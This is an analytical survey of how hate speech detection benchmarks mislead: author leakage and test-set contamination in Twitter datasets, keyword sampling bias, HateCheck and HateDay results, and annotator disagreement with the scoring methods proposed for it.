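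The detector is equally good in both rows. The first row resembles Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and the second is much closer to Twitter, where Founta's group estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets were abusive, depending on the label. To reach 50% precision in the second row, the detector could mistakenly flag at most about 0.9% of the other posts.

Davidson's results show the same effect on real tweets. The best classifier had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its F1 on hate speech was 0.51, with a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.61. Although it mislabelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets as hate speech, there were more than ten times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, so most of the tweets it labelled as hate speech weren't. The overall F1 was still high because three quarters of the tweets were offensive, and the classifier recognised those well.

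### One author's racist tweets

Waseem and Hovy reported that only nine users had written all 1,972 racist tweets in their dataset, but not how many each had written. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that a single account had written 99% of the racist tweets and that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones.

A detector can do well on such data by learning how one person writes and what that person writes about. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that in their copy of the dataset, which was missing some deleted tweets, one user had written 96% of the racist tweets and another 44% of the sexist ones. They calculated that a program that recognised only these two users, and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless, would have an F1 of 87%. Waseem and Hovy's best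 classifier had reached 74%.

To remove this shortcut, Arango's group split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and the test tweets. They tried this on two neural systems, one by Badjatiya and colleagues and one by Agrawal and Awekar, whose reported results were the best on the dataset. In the code, they also found that both systems had used test tweets in training.

In Badjatiya's system, a network first learned a numerical representation of each word from the labelled tweets, and a second model then used these representations to classify tweets. The researchers kept the test tweets out of the second model's training data but not the network's. Agrawal and Awekar included each hateful tweet three times to get more hateful examples, and only then divided the data into training and test sets. If 15% of the data goes into the test set, the probability that a hateful tweet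 there has at least one identical copy in the training set is 1 − 0.15², or about 98%.

The table shows what happened when Arango's group corrected these mistakes and then made the test harder. The figures are macro-averaged F1, the plain average of each category's F1 score.

| Test | Badjatiya and colleagues | Agrawal and Awekar |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure, repeated | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Test tweets kept out of training | 73.1 | 79.6 |
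| No author in both training and test tweets | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Trained on all the data, tested on another dataset | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The first two rows distinguish racist, sexist and harmless tweets, and the last two only hateful and harmless ones, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Keeping authors separate between the training and test sets is also a severe test here, because if the one prolific author's tweets are all in the training set, hardly any racist tweets are left to test on. The last row is stronger evidence because it uses a separate collection, made for a 2019 contest on hate speech against immigrants and women. On that data, both systems found only about one hateful tweet in eight. A program that labelled every tweet harmless would score 37.

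Arango and colleagues then tried to repair the training data by keeping at most 250 tweets per author in each category and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. The new set was only half as large, but F1 on the contest's hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 for one system and 62 for the other. However, 42% of the contest tweets are hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would score 59. The retrained systems improved mostly by flagging more tweets, and their precision on hateful tweets was 45% and 48%. Limiting each author's tweets is still sensible, but it didn't produce a good detector.

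Researchers can apply such a limit only if they know which tweets share an author. Arango's group asked for this information, but the contest's organisers declined, citing users' privacy and arguing that hate speech detection should be about language, not users. An organiser could meet both concerns by publishing only the number of tweets per author, or by replacing names with random codes, though someone could still find an author by searching for a tweet's text.

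The researchers' own programs contaminated the training set by copying test tweets into it. Arango's experiments don't show whether large language models have also memorised these datasets from the web. The risk probably differs between the datasets. Davidson's group published the text of each tweet with its label, while Waseem and Hovy published only tweet IDs and labels, so to memorise their labelled tweets a model would need to have been trained on a copy that someone else had put together.

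### Football and slurs

The search terms used to gather tweets can mislead a detector as much as the tweets' authors can. Wiegand's group listed the words most strongly associated with abuse in two of the datasets. Nearly all of the top ten in Founta's dataset were insults or swear words, but the top ten in Waseem and Hovy's included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on football.

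The researchers then trained a classifier on Waseem and Hovy's data and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, though at most 5% were. They also trained and tested it on the original data after deleting 25 words that have nothing to do with abuse, and its F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. The drop probably understates the problem, since they looked for such words only among the 100 most strongly associated with abuse.

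Keyword searches for slurs favour explicit abuse, which uses insulting words, over implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes, jokes or sarcasm. Every tweet in Davidson's dataset contains a term from Hatebase, and a classifier trained on it did badly on hate speech that lacked the strongest slurs. One tweet it classed as neither hateful nor offensive argued that only Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to be alive in the United States.

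Many of the search terms Waseem and Hovy used to collect their data were topics. Wiegand and colleagues found that only 44% of the abusive posts in that data contained a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 76% in Founta's largely random sample. So a topic search can find plenty of implicit abuse, but only about those topics. Wiegand's group left open whether Founta's figure is higher because most abuse on Twitter is explicit or because crowd workers notice explicit abuse more easily.

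The clearest test of a dataset is whether a detector trained on it works on other data. Wiegand's group trained the same simple classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the others. Trained on Founta's tweets, it had an F1 of 87.3 on that dataset and 84.7 on a large set of Wikipedia comments. Both datasets were sampled mostly at random. Trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets, it scored 80.5 on that dataset but between 53 and 62 on the other five. A change of source alone probably doesn't explain this drop, because the classifier trained on Founta's tweets did nearly as well on comments from a different website.

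### Letting old detectors choose the tweets

Keyword searches cost less than random sampling but produce a narrower, less representative set of tweets. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, tried a compromise called pooling, which has been used for decades to test search engines. They started with a large random sample of tweets and trained five kinds of classifier on each of five existing datasets, including Waseem and Hovy's and Davidson's. They kept every tweet that any of the classifiers rated as hateful above a set threshold, then randomly selected tweets from this pool to label.

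Three crowd workers labelled each tweet in steps. They marked any language that was derogatory or encouraged violence, identified the group it targeted, and then judged whether the tweet was hateful. The researchers discarded 274 of the 4,999 tweets because a final judgement contradicted the earlier steps. About 14% of the tweets were hateful, a higher share than in Davidson's dataset. No author wrote more than 15 of the labelled tweets.

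A keyword search using a list of known hate words would have missed about 13% of the hateful tweets in the pooled data and 9% of those in Founta's. The reported figures, 14.6% and 10.4%, are the number of hateful tweets with no listed word divided by the number with at least one. The improvement is modest, probably because detectors trained on keyword data mostly detect the same keywords.

Rahman and colleagues estimated that 0% of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data lack a hate word, reasoning that a search limited to hate words can't find any others. But Wiegand found that more than half of the abusive tweets in that dataset had no abusive word. The two groups used different word lists, but the original search terms included "MKR" and "gamergate", neither of which is a slur, so 0% is almost certainly too low.

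The researchers then tested three detectors on pooled tweets they had set aside. BERT, a language model they trained further on the pooled data, had an F1 of 47.8 on hateful tweets with a listed word and 26.7 on those without. Only 15 hateful tweets had no listed word. BERT found four of them, and the other two detectors found two and one. These results support the general point that detectors lean on familiar words, but 15 tweets are too few to rank the three detectors.

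The labels are also weak. Workers agreed on 72% of labels, but Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among multiple annotators, was only 0.16. Rahman's group argue that kappa is misleading when hateful tweets are rare, and that checking each worker's consistency is more useful for such a subjective task. But consistent workers can still disagree with each other about which tweets are hateful, and a detector's F1 then depends partly on who labelled the test set.

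### HateCheck

A single F1 score doesn't show what a detector gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore wrote *HateCheck*, a set of test cases for 29 separate abilities, which they chose by reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. The short texts for each ability all have the same correct label. *HateCheck* works much like the hidden tests for code, except that people had to confirm the expected answers.

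Many of the texts come in contrasting types. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women", which a detector should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it shouldn't. Other tests cover hate expressed through slurs or swearing, and counter speech, which quotes or mentions a hateful remark to object to it. A detector that has only learned to spot slurs will fail on counter speech, even if it scores well on a dataset where slurs and hate usually occur together. Röttger's group found critical weaknesses in every kind of system they tested, including two popular commercial ones.

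*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages. Its 36,582 cases, written by native speakers, cover 27 abilities in most of the languages. Some abilities, such as recognising slurs that a group has reclaimed, didn't carry over because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

These tests can show that a detector has a particular fault, but a high score is weak evidence of how well it will do on a real website. The test texts are short and unambiguous by design, whereas real posts contain spelling mistakes and private jokes, and may reply to messages that the annotator can't see. The number of cases per ability also doesn't reflect how often each problem occurs.

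### HateDay

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how well hate speech detectors work on ordinary Twitter traffic. They started with nearly all tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, about 375 million. After removing retweets, they drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and another 20,000 each for India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States, where people mostly tweet in English. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, and each tweet received the majority label.

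On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

The researchers scored detectors by average precision. The detector ranks all tweets from most to least hateful, and average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each truly hateful tweet in the ranking. If a set has three hateful tweets and the detector ranks them 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and their average is 0.6. A random ranking scores roughly the share of hateful tweets in the set, which is 0.7% here.

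Across all the detectors, average precision was 87.2% on *HateCheck*, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on *HateDay*. One of the best was Perspective, a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments, which has a separate score for attacks on people's identity. Its results varied a great deal by language:

| Language | Academic datasets | *HateCheck* | *HateDay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
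| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | – | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |

English has the second-highest score on the academic datasets and the lowest on *HateDay*, while the French score hardly changes. The academic datasets therefore inflate scores by different amounts for different languages, so a user can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The results can also mislead users about which languages a tool handles well. Perspective is an online service, and its operator can change the model behind it, so scoring the same tweets later may give different figures.

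Part of the drop on *HateDay* comes from the base rate, as in the worked example. A detector with an average precision of 9.4% is about 13 times better than a random ranking. But people who run a website face the real base rate, so the low figure is the one that matters to them.

The detectors also repeatedly mistook merely offensive tweets for hateful ones. These made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country ranked highest. Other highly ranked tweets quoted someone else's hateful remarks, or were replies that might have been hateful in a context the annotators couldn't see.

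Differences in definition probably account for some of the remaining errors. Tonneau and colleagues count attacks on political groups as hate speech, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin. Attacks on political groups made up 66% of the hate speech in the German sample. Founta's definition doesn't list politics among its grounds, and a detector trained on data labelled under a similar definition would have learned not to flag these tweets.

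Some samples contain very few hateful tweets. The Kenyan sample has about 40 (0.2%), so a detector's score there could change noticeably if annotators had judged a handful of them differently. All the tweets also come from a single day, and the news on another day might have led to different targets of hate. The two general language models tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, were 8-billion-parameter versions, chosen to save computing power. Current models are far stronger, and these results don't show how well they would do.

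Tonneau's group concluded that the public detectors they tested make too many mistakes to remove posts automatically. A site could catch more hate speech by having moderators review flagged posts, but they would have a lot to read. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, and the detector from the worked example finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one in nine flagged posts would be hateful.

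## Hate speech: annotators who disagree

An F1 score for hate speech detection treats one label per post as correct, even if the annotators gave different ones. The HateXplain dataset is useful for studying how much this matters because it includes every annotator's label, not just the majority's. To build it, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) searched Twitter and Gab, a social network with little moderation, for posts containing terms from lists of hateful words, and kept 20,148. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Workers also highlighted the words that justified a label of hate speech or offensive.

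Mathew and colleagues tested 621 workers on a trial batch and kept the 253 who did well, but agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was still only 0.46. They report that this is much higher than for other hate speech datasets, although it is well below the usual threshold of 0.67. They used the majority label for each post and left out the 919 posts on which the three workers gave three different answers.

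### Where the annotators split

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the workers' individual labels. On 48.7% of the training posts, one of the three workers disagreed with the other two. The test set had 950 such posts, and on 405 of them (42.6%) the workers were split between hate speech and offensive, and none chose normal.

Muhumuza and colleagues describe this as a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between hate and offence, which is a little strong. Two workers can differ in three ways (hate or offensive, offensive or normal, hate or normal), so an even spread would put 33% of the disputes at that boundary. On the other 57.4% of disputed posts, at least one worker labelled the post normal, which is a more basic disagreement. The paper's significance test is for a different finding, that workers disagreed more often on posts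 with the majority label offensive (67.9%) than on those labelled hate speech (50.5%) or normal (35.5%). Some of that difference is expected, because offensive is the middle category and workers can depart from it in either direction.

The researchers then trained the language model BERT in three ways. One version learned the majority label for each post, and another learned the proportion of workers who chose each label. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 workers who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged these outputs to make a prediction. The table shows how often each version gave the majority label.

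| Test posts | Majority labels | Proportions | One output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| All three workers agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Workers disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disagreed, hate or offensive only | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Disagreed, majority label offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |

Every version is at least 22 points less accurate on disputed posts than on undisputed ones, which the overall figure of 69% doesn't show. The 57.9% accuracy on disputed posts is better than it looks, because when the workers split two to one, only two thirds of their own labels match the majority, so a typical worker would score 67%. Posts at the boundary between hate and offence were no harder for BERT than other disputed posts.

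Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can recover what the majority vote discarded, and that researchers have to change how they collect labels. Their experiment can't fully support this because it scores every version against the same majority labels they call unreliable, so a model that had learned the dissenting worker's view would score lower for it. Averaging 106 outputs is also close to taking a vote again, as the researchers acknowledge.

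Their result on confidence has more practical value. When the version trained on majority labels was wrong about a post at the boundary between hate and offence, it gave its answer an average probability of 0.71. If a website removed posts automatically when the detector was confident and sent only the rest to a moderator, the moderator might never see these mistakes. For the version with one output per worker, the average probability was 0.50, though averaging many outputs tends to lower confidence whether or not the model has learned anything about the disagreement.

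### Carelessness, rules, wording and values

Annotators can disagree because one of them clicked the wrong button, the guidelines are vague, the post is ambiguous, or they have different ideas of what is hateful. Better checks would reduce misclicks, and clearer guidelines would reduce disagreement about the rules. Showing annotators the rest of the conversation might settle an ambiguous post, but better procedures won't make people share the same values. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, add that one person may answer the same question differently on different days.

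Muhumuza's group used the highlighted words to check whether workers had been careless. For each pair of workers, it measured overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. Among pairs in which one worker chose "hate speech" and the other chose "offensive", 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for these pairs and 0.57 for pairs who agreed on the label, a difference that could be due to chance.

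Workers who mark the same words have probably read the post, but they may have understood the definition of hate speech differently, so the test can't separate unclear guidelines from differing values. The test is weaker still because, according to a footnote in the HateXplain paper, Mathew's group couldn't always get the worker who had labelled a post to do the highlighting. In a conference abstract, Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different values about where hate begins, but they acknowledge in the full paper that three workers per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

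A direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask people the same question twice. In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) had annotators label Slovenian tweets as acceptable, inappropriate, offensive or violent, and gave each annotator some tweets twice. Annotators gave the same label both times on 88% of the repeated tweets, and two different annotators agreed on 79%. If annotators had identical opinions but were this inconsistent, they would disagree with each other about 12% of the time, compared with the observed 21%. By this estimate, a little over half of the disagreement is inconsistency and the rest reflects lasting differences between people. The true share of inconsistency may be higher, since people who remember their first answer are likely to repeat it.

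Some disputed labels are poor. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model whose answers differed from the labels on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection reviewed these posts and found problems with 335 of the labels, including posts labelled normal that insulted people for their identity. If the model was right on all 335, its accuracy would be 86% instead of 69%. That is an upper limit, because the model's answer may also be wrong when the label is bad, and the reviewers didn't check the posts on which the model and the label agreed.

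### Tweets in African American English

Disagreement caused by annotators' backgrounds can turn into a consistent error. African American English is a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and some of its everyday words are insults when outsiders use them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless. Perspective, the detection tool, gave it a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday".

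Sap's group used an automatic detector to estimate how likely each tweet in Davidson's and Founta's datasets was to be in African American English. This likelihood correlated with Davidson's label "offensive" (0.42) and Founta's label "abusive" (0.35). The group then trained a classifier on each dataset and counted its errors on tweets labelled as not offensive or not abusive.

| Training data and error | African American English | White-aligned English |
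|---|---|---|
| Davidson: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

White-aligned English is the wording that the detector associates with white users. The classifier trained on Founta's data labelled 30.5% of the spam, abusive and hateful tweets in White-aligned English as harmless, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English. In a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their race, the Davidson classifier labelled 20.0% of Black users' tweets and 13.5% of white users' tweets as offensive.

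A correlation alone doesn't show that the annotators were wrong. Davidson's group found its tweets by searching for listed terms, so the tweets in African American English could have contained more offensive words than usual. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Separate groups of crowd workers saw the tweets alone, with a note about their dialect, or with a prompt to think about the author's likely race. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the tweets in African American English:

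| What workers were told | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both notes significantly reduced the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone, but only the note about race had a significant effect on whether the workers themselves were offended. So part of the original offensiveness ratings came from workers misjudging the dialect, which a single sentence in the instructions partly corrected. The workers, 75% of whom were white, may also have answered more cautiously once they knew race was involved, to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from better understanding.

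### Annotators' attitudes

Two years later, in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked whether people's beliefs predict their ratings. They had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answer questionnaires on subjects such as free speech, tradition and race. Five posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English and five only contained swearing.

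Participants' beliefs correlated strongly with how racist they rated the prejudiced posts. People who scored high on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57), as did conservatives (−0.44), while those who thought hate speech does serious harm rated them as more racist (0.53). Race mattered less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59.

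The results for African American English were much weaker. Participants' racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with their ratings of racism, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants didn't differ in how offensive they found the posts, which doesn't fit the explanation that only white annotators misread the dialect. However, a second study with 173 people and 571 posts found that conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist.

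Participants in both studies gave their own opinions without a definition to follow, and detailed instructions would probably have reduced the effect of their beliefs. The results still matter for any dataset with three labels per post, because a different three people could produce a different majority. *Annotators with Attitudes* also compared Perspective's scores for prejudiced posts with people's ratings of racism. The correlation was 0.29 for raters with high scores on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those with low scores, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

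### One rule or many opinions

Researchers can try to eliminate disagreement or record it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. In a prescriptive project, annotators apply detailed guidelines regardless of their own views. A descriptive project asks annotators for their own views and keeps every answer. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate and object mainly to datasets that follow neither, because their labels mix rules and opinions in a way nobody can interpret.

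They showed the difference with 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 of Davidson's tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition worked no better than asking annotators for their personal opinions. This is a reason to be cautious about the many datasets that gave crowd workers a one-paragraph definition and then treated the majority label as fact.

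The best argument for strict guidelines is that a website has to either remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts alike. In 2021 a whistleblower released 300 pages of guidelines that Facebook's moderators used, and a company with rules like these needs training data that follows them. People can also criticise written rules in a way that they can't criticise the private opinions of crowd workers. If annotators are supposed to apply a rule, each disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the rule, which the researchers can fix. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they used for each post. This would show whether annotators who disagreed chose different rules or read the same rule differently.

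Guidelines can't cover every case, however, and moderators disagree too. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study that found a kappa of 0.46 among moderators of a popular Reddit forum. *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection* (Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues, 2022) describes choosing a definition of hate speech as a political task, because the definition determines which groups are protected. The people targeted by hate speech may have no part in that choice.

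One reason to record each annotator's opinion is that a majority vote can hide the opinions of small groups. Suppose 20% of annotators belong to a group that a post insults, that all of them find it hateful, and that nobody else does. The chance that at least two of three randomly chosen annotators belong to the group is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. Adding annotators makes the group less likely to have a majority, and with nine annotators the chance falls to about 2%. Keeping all the labels would preserve the group's opinions, and a website could then choose to give them more weight.

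Recording each annotator's label separately also shows which posts people dispute. Discarding disputed posts makes a test easier, as *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification* (Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu, 2025) found with Turkish tweets. On HateXplain, discarding them would raise BERT's accuracy from 69% to 80% with no change to the model. Dehghan and colleagues also describe an experiment that divided annotators into lenient and strict groups. A classifier trained on the lenient group's labels scored 87.5% on that group's test set and 64.5% on the strict group's.

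The descriptive approach also has drawbacks. Three or five crowd workers are too few to represent a population's opinion, which Röttger and colleagues estimate takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post. Without a right answer, researchers also find it hard to tell a careless label from a sincere minority view. Recruiting annotators from the targeted groups, which Muhumuza and colleagues recommend, means paying people to read abuse directed at them. They say this work should at least be voluntary and fairly paid, with mental health support.

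Muhumuza and colleagues also suggest replacing the hate and offensive labels with a scale from 1 to 5, and expect annotators to agree more as a result. Dehghan's review gives some reason to doubt this. It describes an Austrian project in which annotators rated sexist comments from 0 to 4 and disagreed most about the exact degree of sexism.

I don't expect either approach to suit every user, and the choice for a benchmark depends on how its score will be used. A company testing whether a detector follows its policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who wants to know how many users would accept the detector's decisions needs descriptive ones.

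### Scoring without a single answer

Researchers who keep all the labels need a score that uses them. They usually turn the labels into a soft label, the proportion of annotators who chose each category. Rosso, Taulé and colleagues, in *FairTransNLP*, give the example of a tweet telling women to leave football alone and stick to fashion. Four of six annotators called it sexist, so its soft label is 0.67 sexist and 0.33 not sexist.

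Suppose two of three annotators label a post hate speech and the third labels it offensive. The soft label is 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for hate speech, offensive and normal. Three detectors give these probabilities:

| Detector | Hate speech | Offensive | Normal | Matches majority | Cross-entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.69 | 0.13 |
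| C | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | No | 0.81 | 0.53 |

If p is the annotators' proportion for a category and q the detector's probability, the two measures are

cross-entropy = −Σ p × ln q

distance = Σ |p − q|

Lower is better for both cross-entropy and distance. Accuracy scores A and B as equally good and C as wrong. Cross-entropy ranks B first, and ranks C above A because A gave only 8% to a label that a third of the annotators chose. Distance, which adds up the gaps, ranks A slightly above C. So the choice of measure can change a ranking here too. The lowest possible cross-entropy for this post is 0.64 rather than zero, so a reader can't judge a cross-entropy score without knowing how much the annotators disagreed.

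With three annotators, a soft label is also a rough estimate. If the public is evenly split on a post, three randomly chosen people will all agree a quarter of the time. Some posts with unanimous labels in HateXplain are therefore probably disputed ones whose three annotators happened to agree.

Several contests have scored systems in this way. The first Learning with Disagreements task, in 2021, used five datasets, including jokes, images and tweets with grammatical labels, and measured both F1 and cross-entropy. Basile and colleagues report that models which took disagreement into account had the best cross-entropy in nearly all cases, as expected, since many such models are trained to minimise it. A second contest followed in 2023.

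Rosso and colleagues used the same approach in later contests on sexism and on racial stereotypes in Spanish. They conclude that training on soft labels clearly improves performance, but the results in their overview don't establish this. They score soft and hard submissions with different measures, and in the stereotype contest only one team beat the baseline on soft labels and none did on hard ones. The best cross-entropy in that contest was 0.841, which is hard to interpret without knowing which logarithm the organisers used. A system that answered 50% for every post would score 0.69 with natural logarithms and 1 with logarithms to base 2. On HateXplain, training on proportions left BERT's accuracy unchanged and only made it less confident in its errors.

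### From 0.95 to 0.73

Gordon and colleagues wanted a score that people could read like an ordinary one but that counted each annotator's opinion. Their main example was 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. Between 4 and 10 annotators had labelled each comment as toxic or not. Toxicity is a broader category than hate speech, but annotators disagree about it too.

They first remove inconsistency. Let r be the share of repeated questions on which an annotator gave a different answer the second time, and p the probability that an answer differs from the one this annotator would usually give. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so

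r = 2p(1 − p)

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Among Jigsaw comments on which 55% to 60% of annotators chose the same label, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.176. If a share s of annotators called a comment toxic, the corrected share is

(s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment that six of ten annotators called toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65. The correction moves the share away from an even split because random slips make annotators look more divided than they are. The researchers then draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's answer with each label.

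Gordon and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best published model on the Jigsaw data had an AUC of 0.95. They calculated that a perfect classifier, one that always gave the majority label, would get 0.73 under their method. The drop from 0.95 to 0.73 in their abstract therefore compares two different classifiers. When they applied the method to a real model, its AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50, while its precision hardly changed.

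The same calculation hardly affected tasks on which people agree. A perfect classifier was still 99.7% accurate at choosing the meaning of a word in a sentence, and 91.1% accurate at labelling small photographs. The drop on toxicity therefore comes from disagreement about toxicity, not just from the method.

The 0.73 figure is approximate. When Gordon's group estimated p from patterns in the annotators' answers instead of repeated questions, the perfect classifier scored 0.81. The 0.73 also isn't a true ceiling for AUC, because a classifier that outputs only the majority label gives the same score to a comment that 40% of people find toxic and one that nobody finds toxic. A classifier that predicted the percentages could rank those two correctly and get a higher AUC. The method gives good evidence that ordinary scores greatly overestimate how many people would agree with a detector, but it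 doesn't determine by how much.

Annotator disagreement affects rare labels most. Gordon and colleagues note that the majority of annotators chose hate speech for 5% of the tweets in Davidson's dataset, but all of them did so for only 1.3%. For nearly three quarters of the hateful tweets in that benchmark, a detector that rejected the hate speech label would have agreed with at least one annotator.

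### Language models in place of annotators

Researchers can run the same prompt through a large language model many times and use the proportions of its answers as a soft label, which could in principle supply the missing opinions cheaply. But those proportions measure the model's uncertainty, and a model can give the same answer nearly every time even when half the public rejects it.

Another approach is to tell the model whom to imitate. Dehghan's review describes a 2024 study in which researchers told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to annotate posts as, for example, a woman, and warned that the models' labels could be biased. The results in *Annotators with Attitudes* suggest that a prompt giving only an annotator's gender also leaves out most of the information a model needs to predict the label. Participants' beliefs about race and hate speech predicted their ratings of prejudiced posts much better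 than their own race or gender did.
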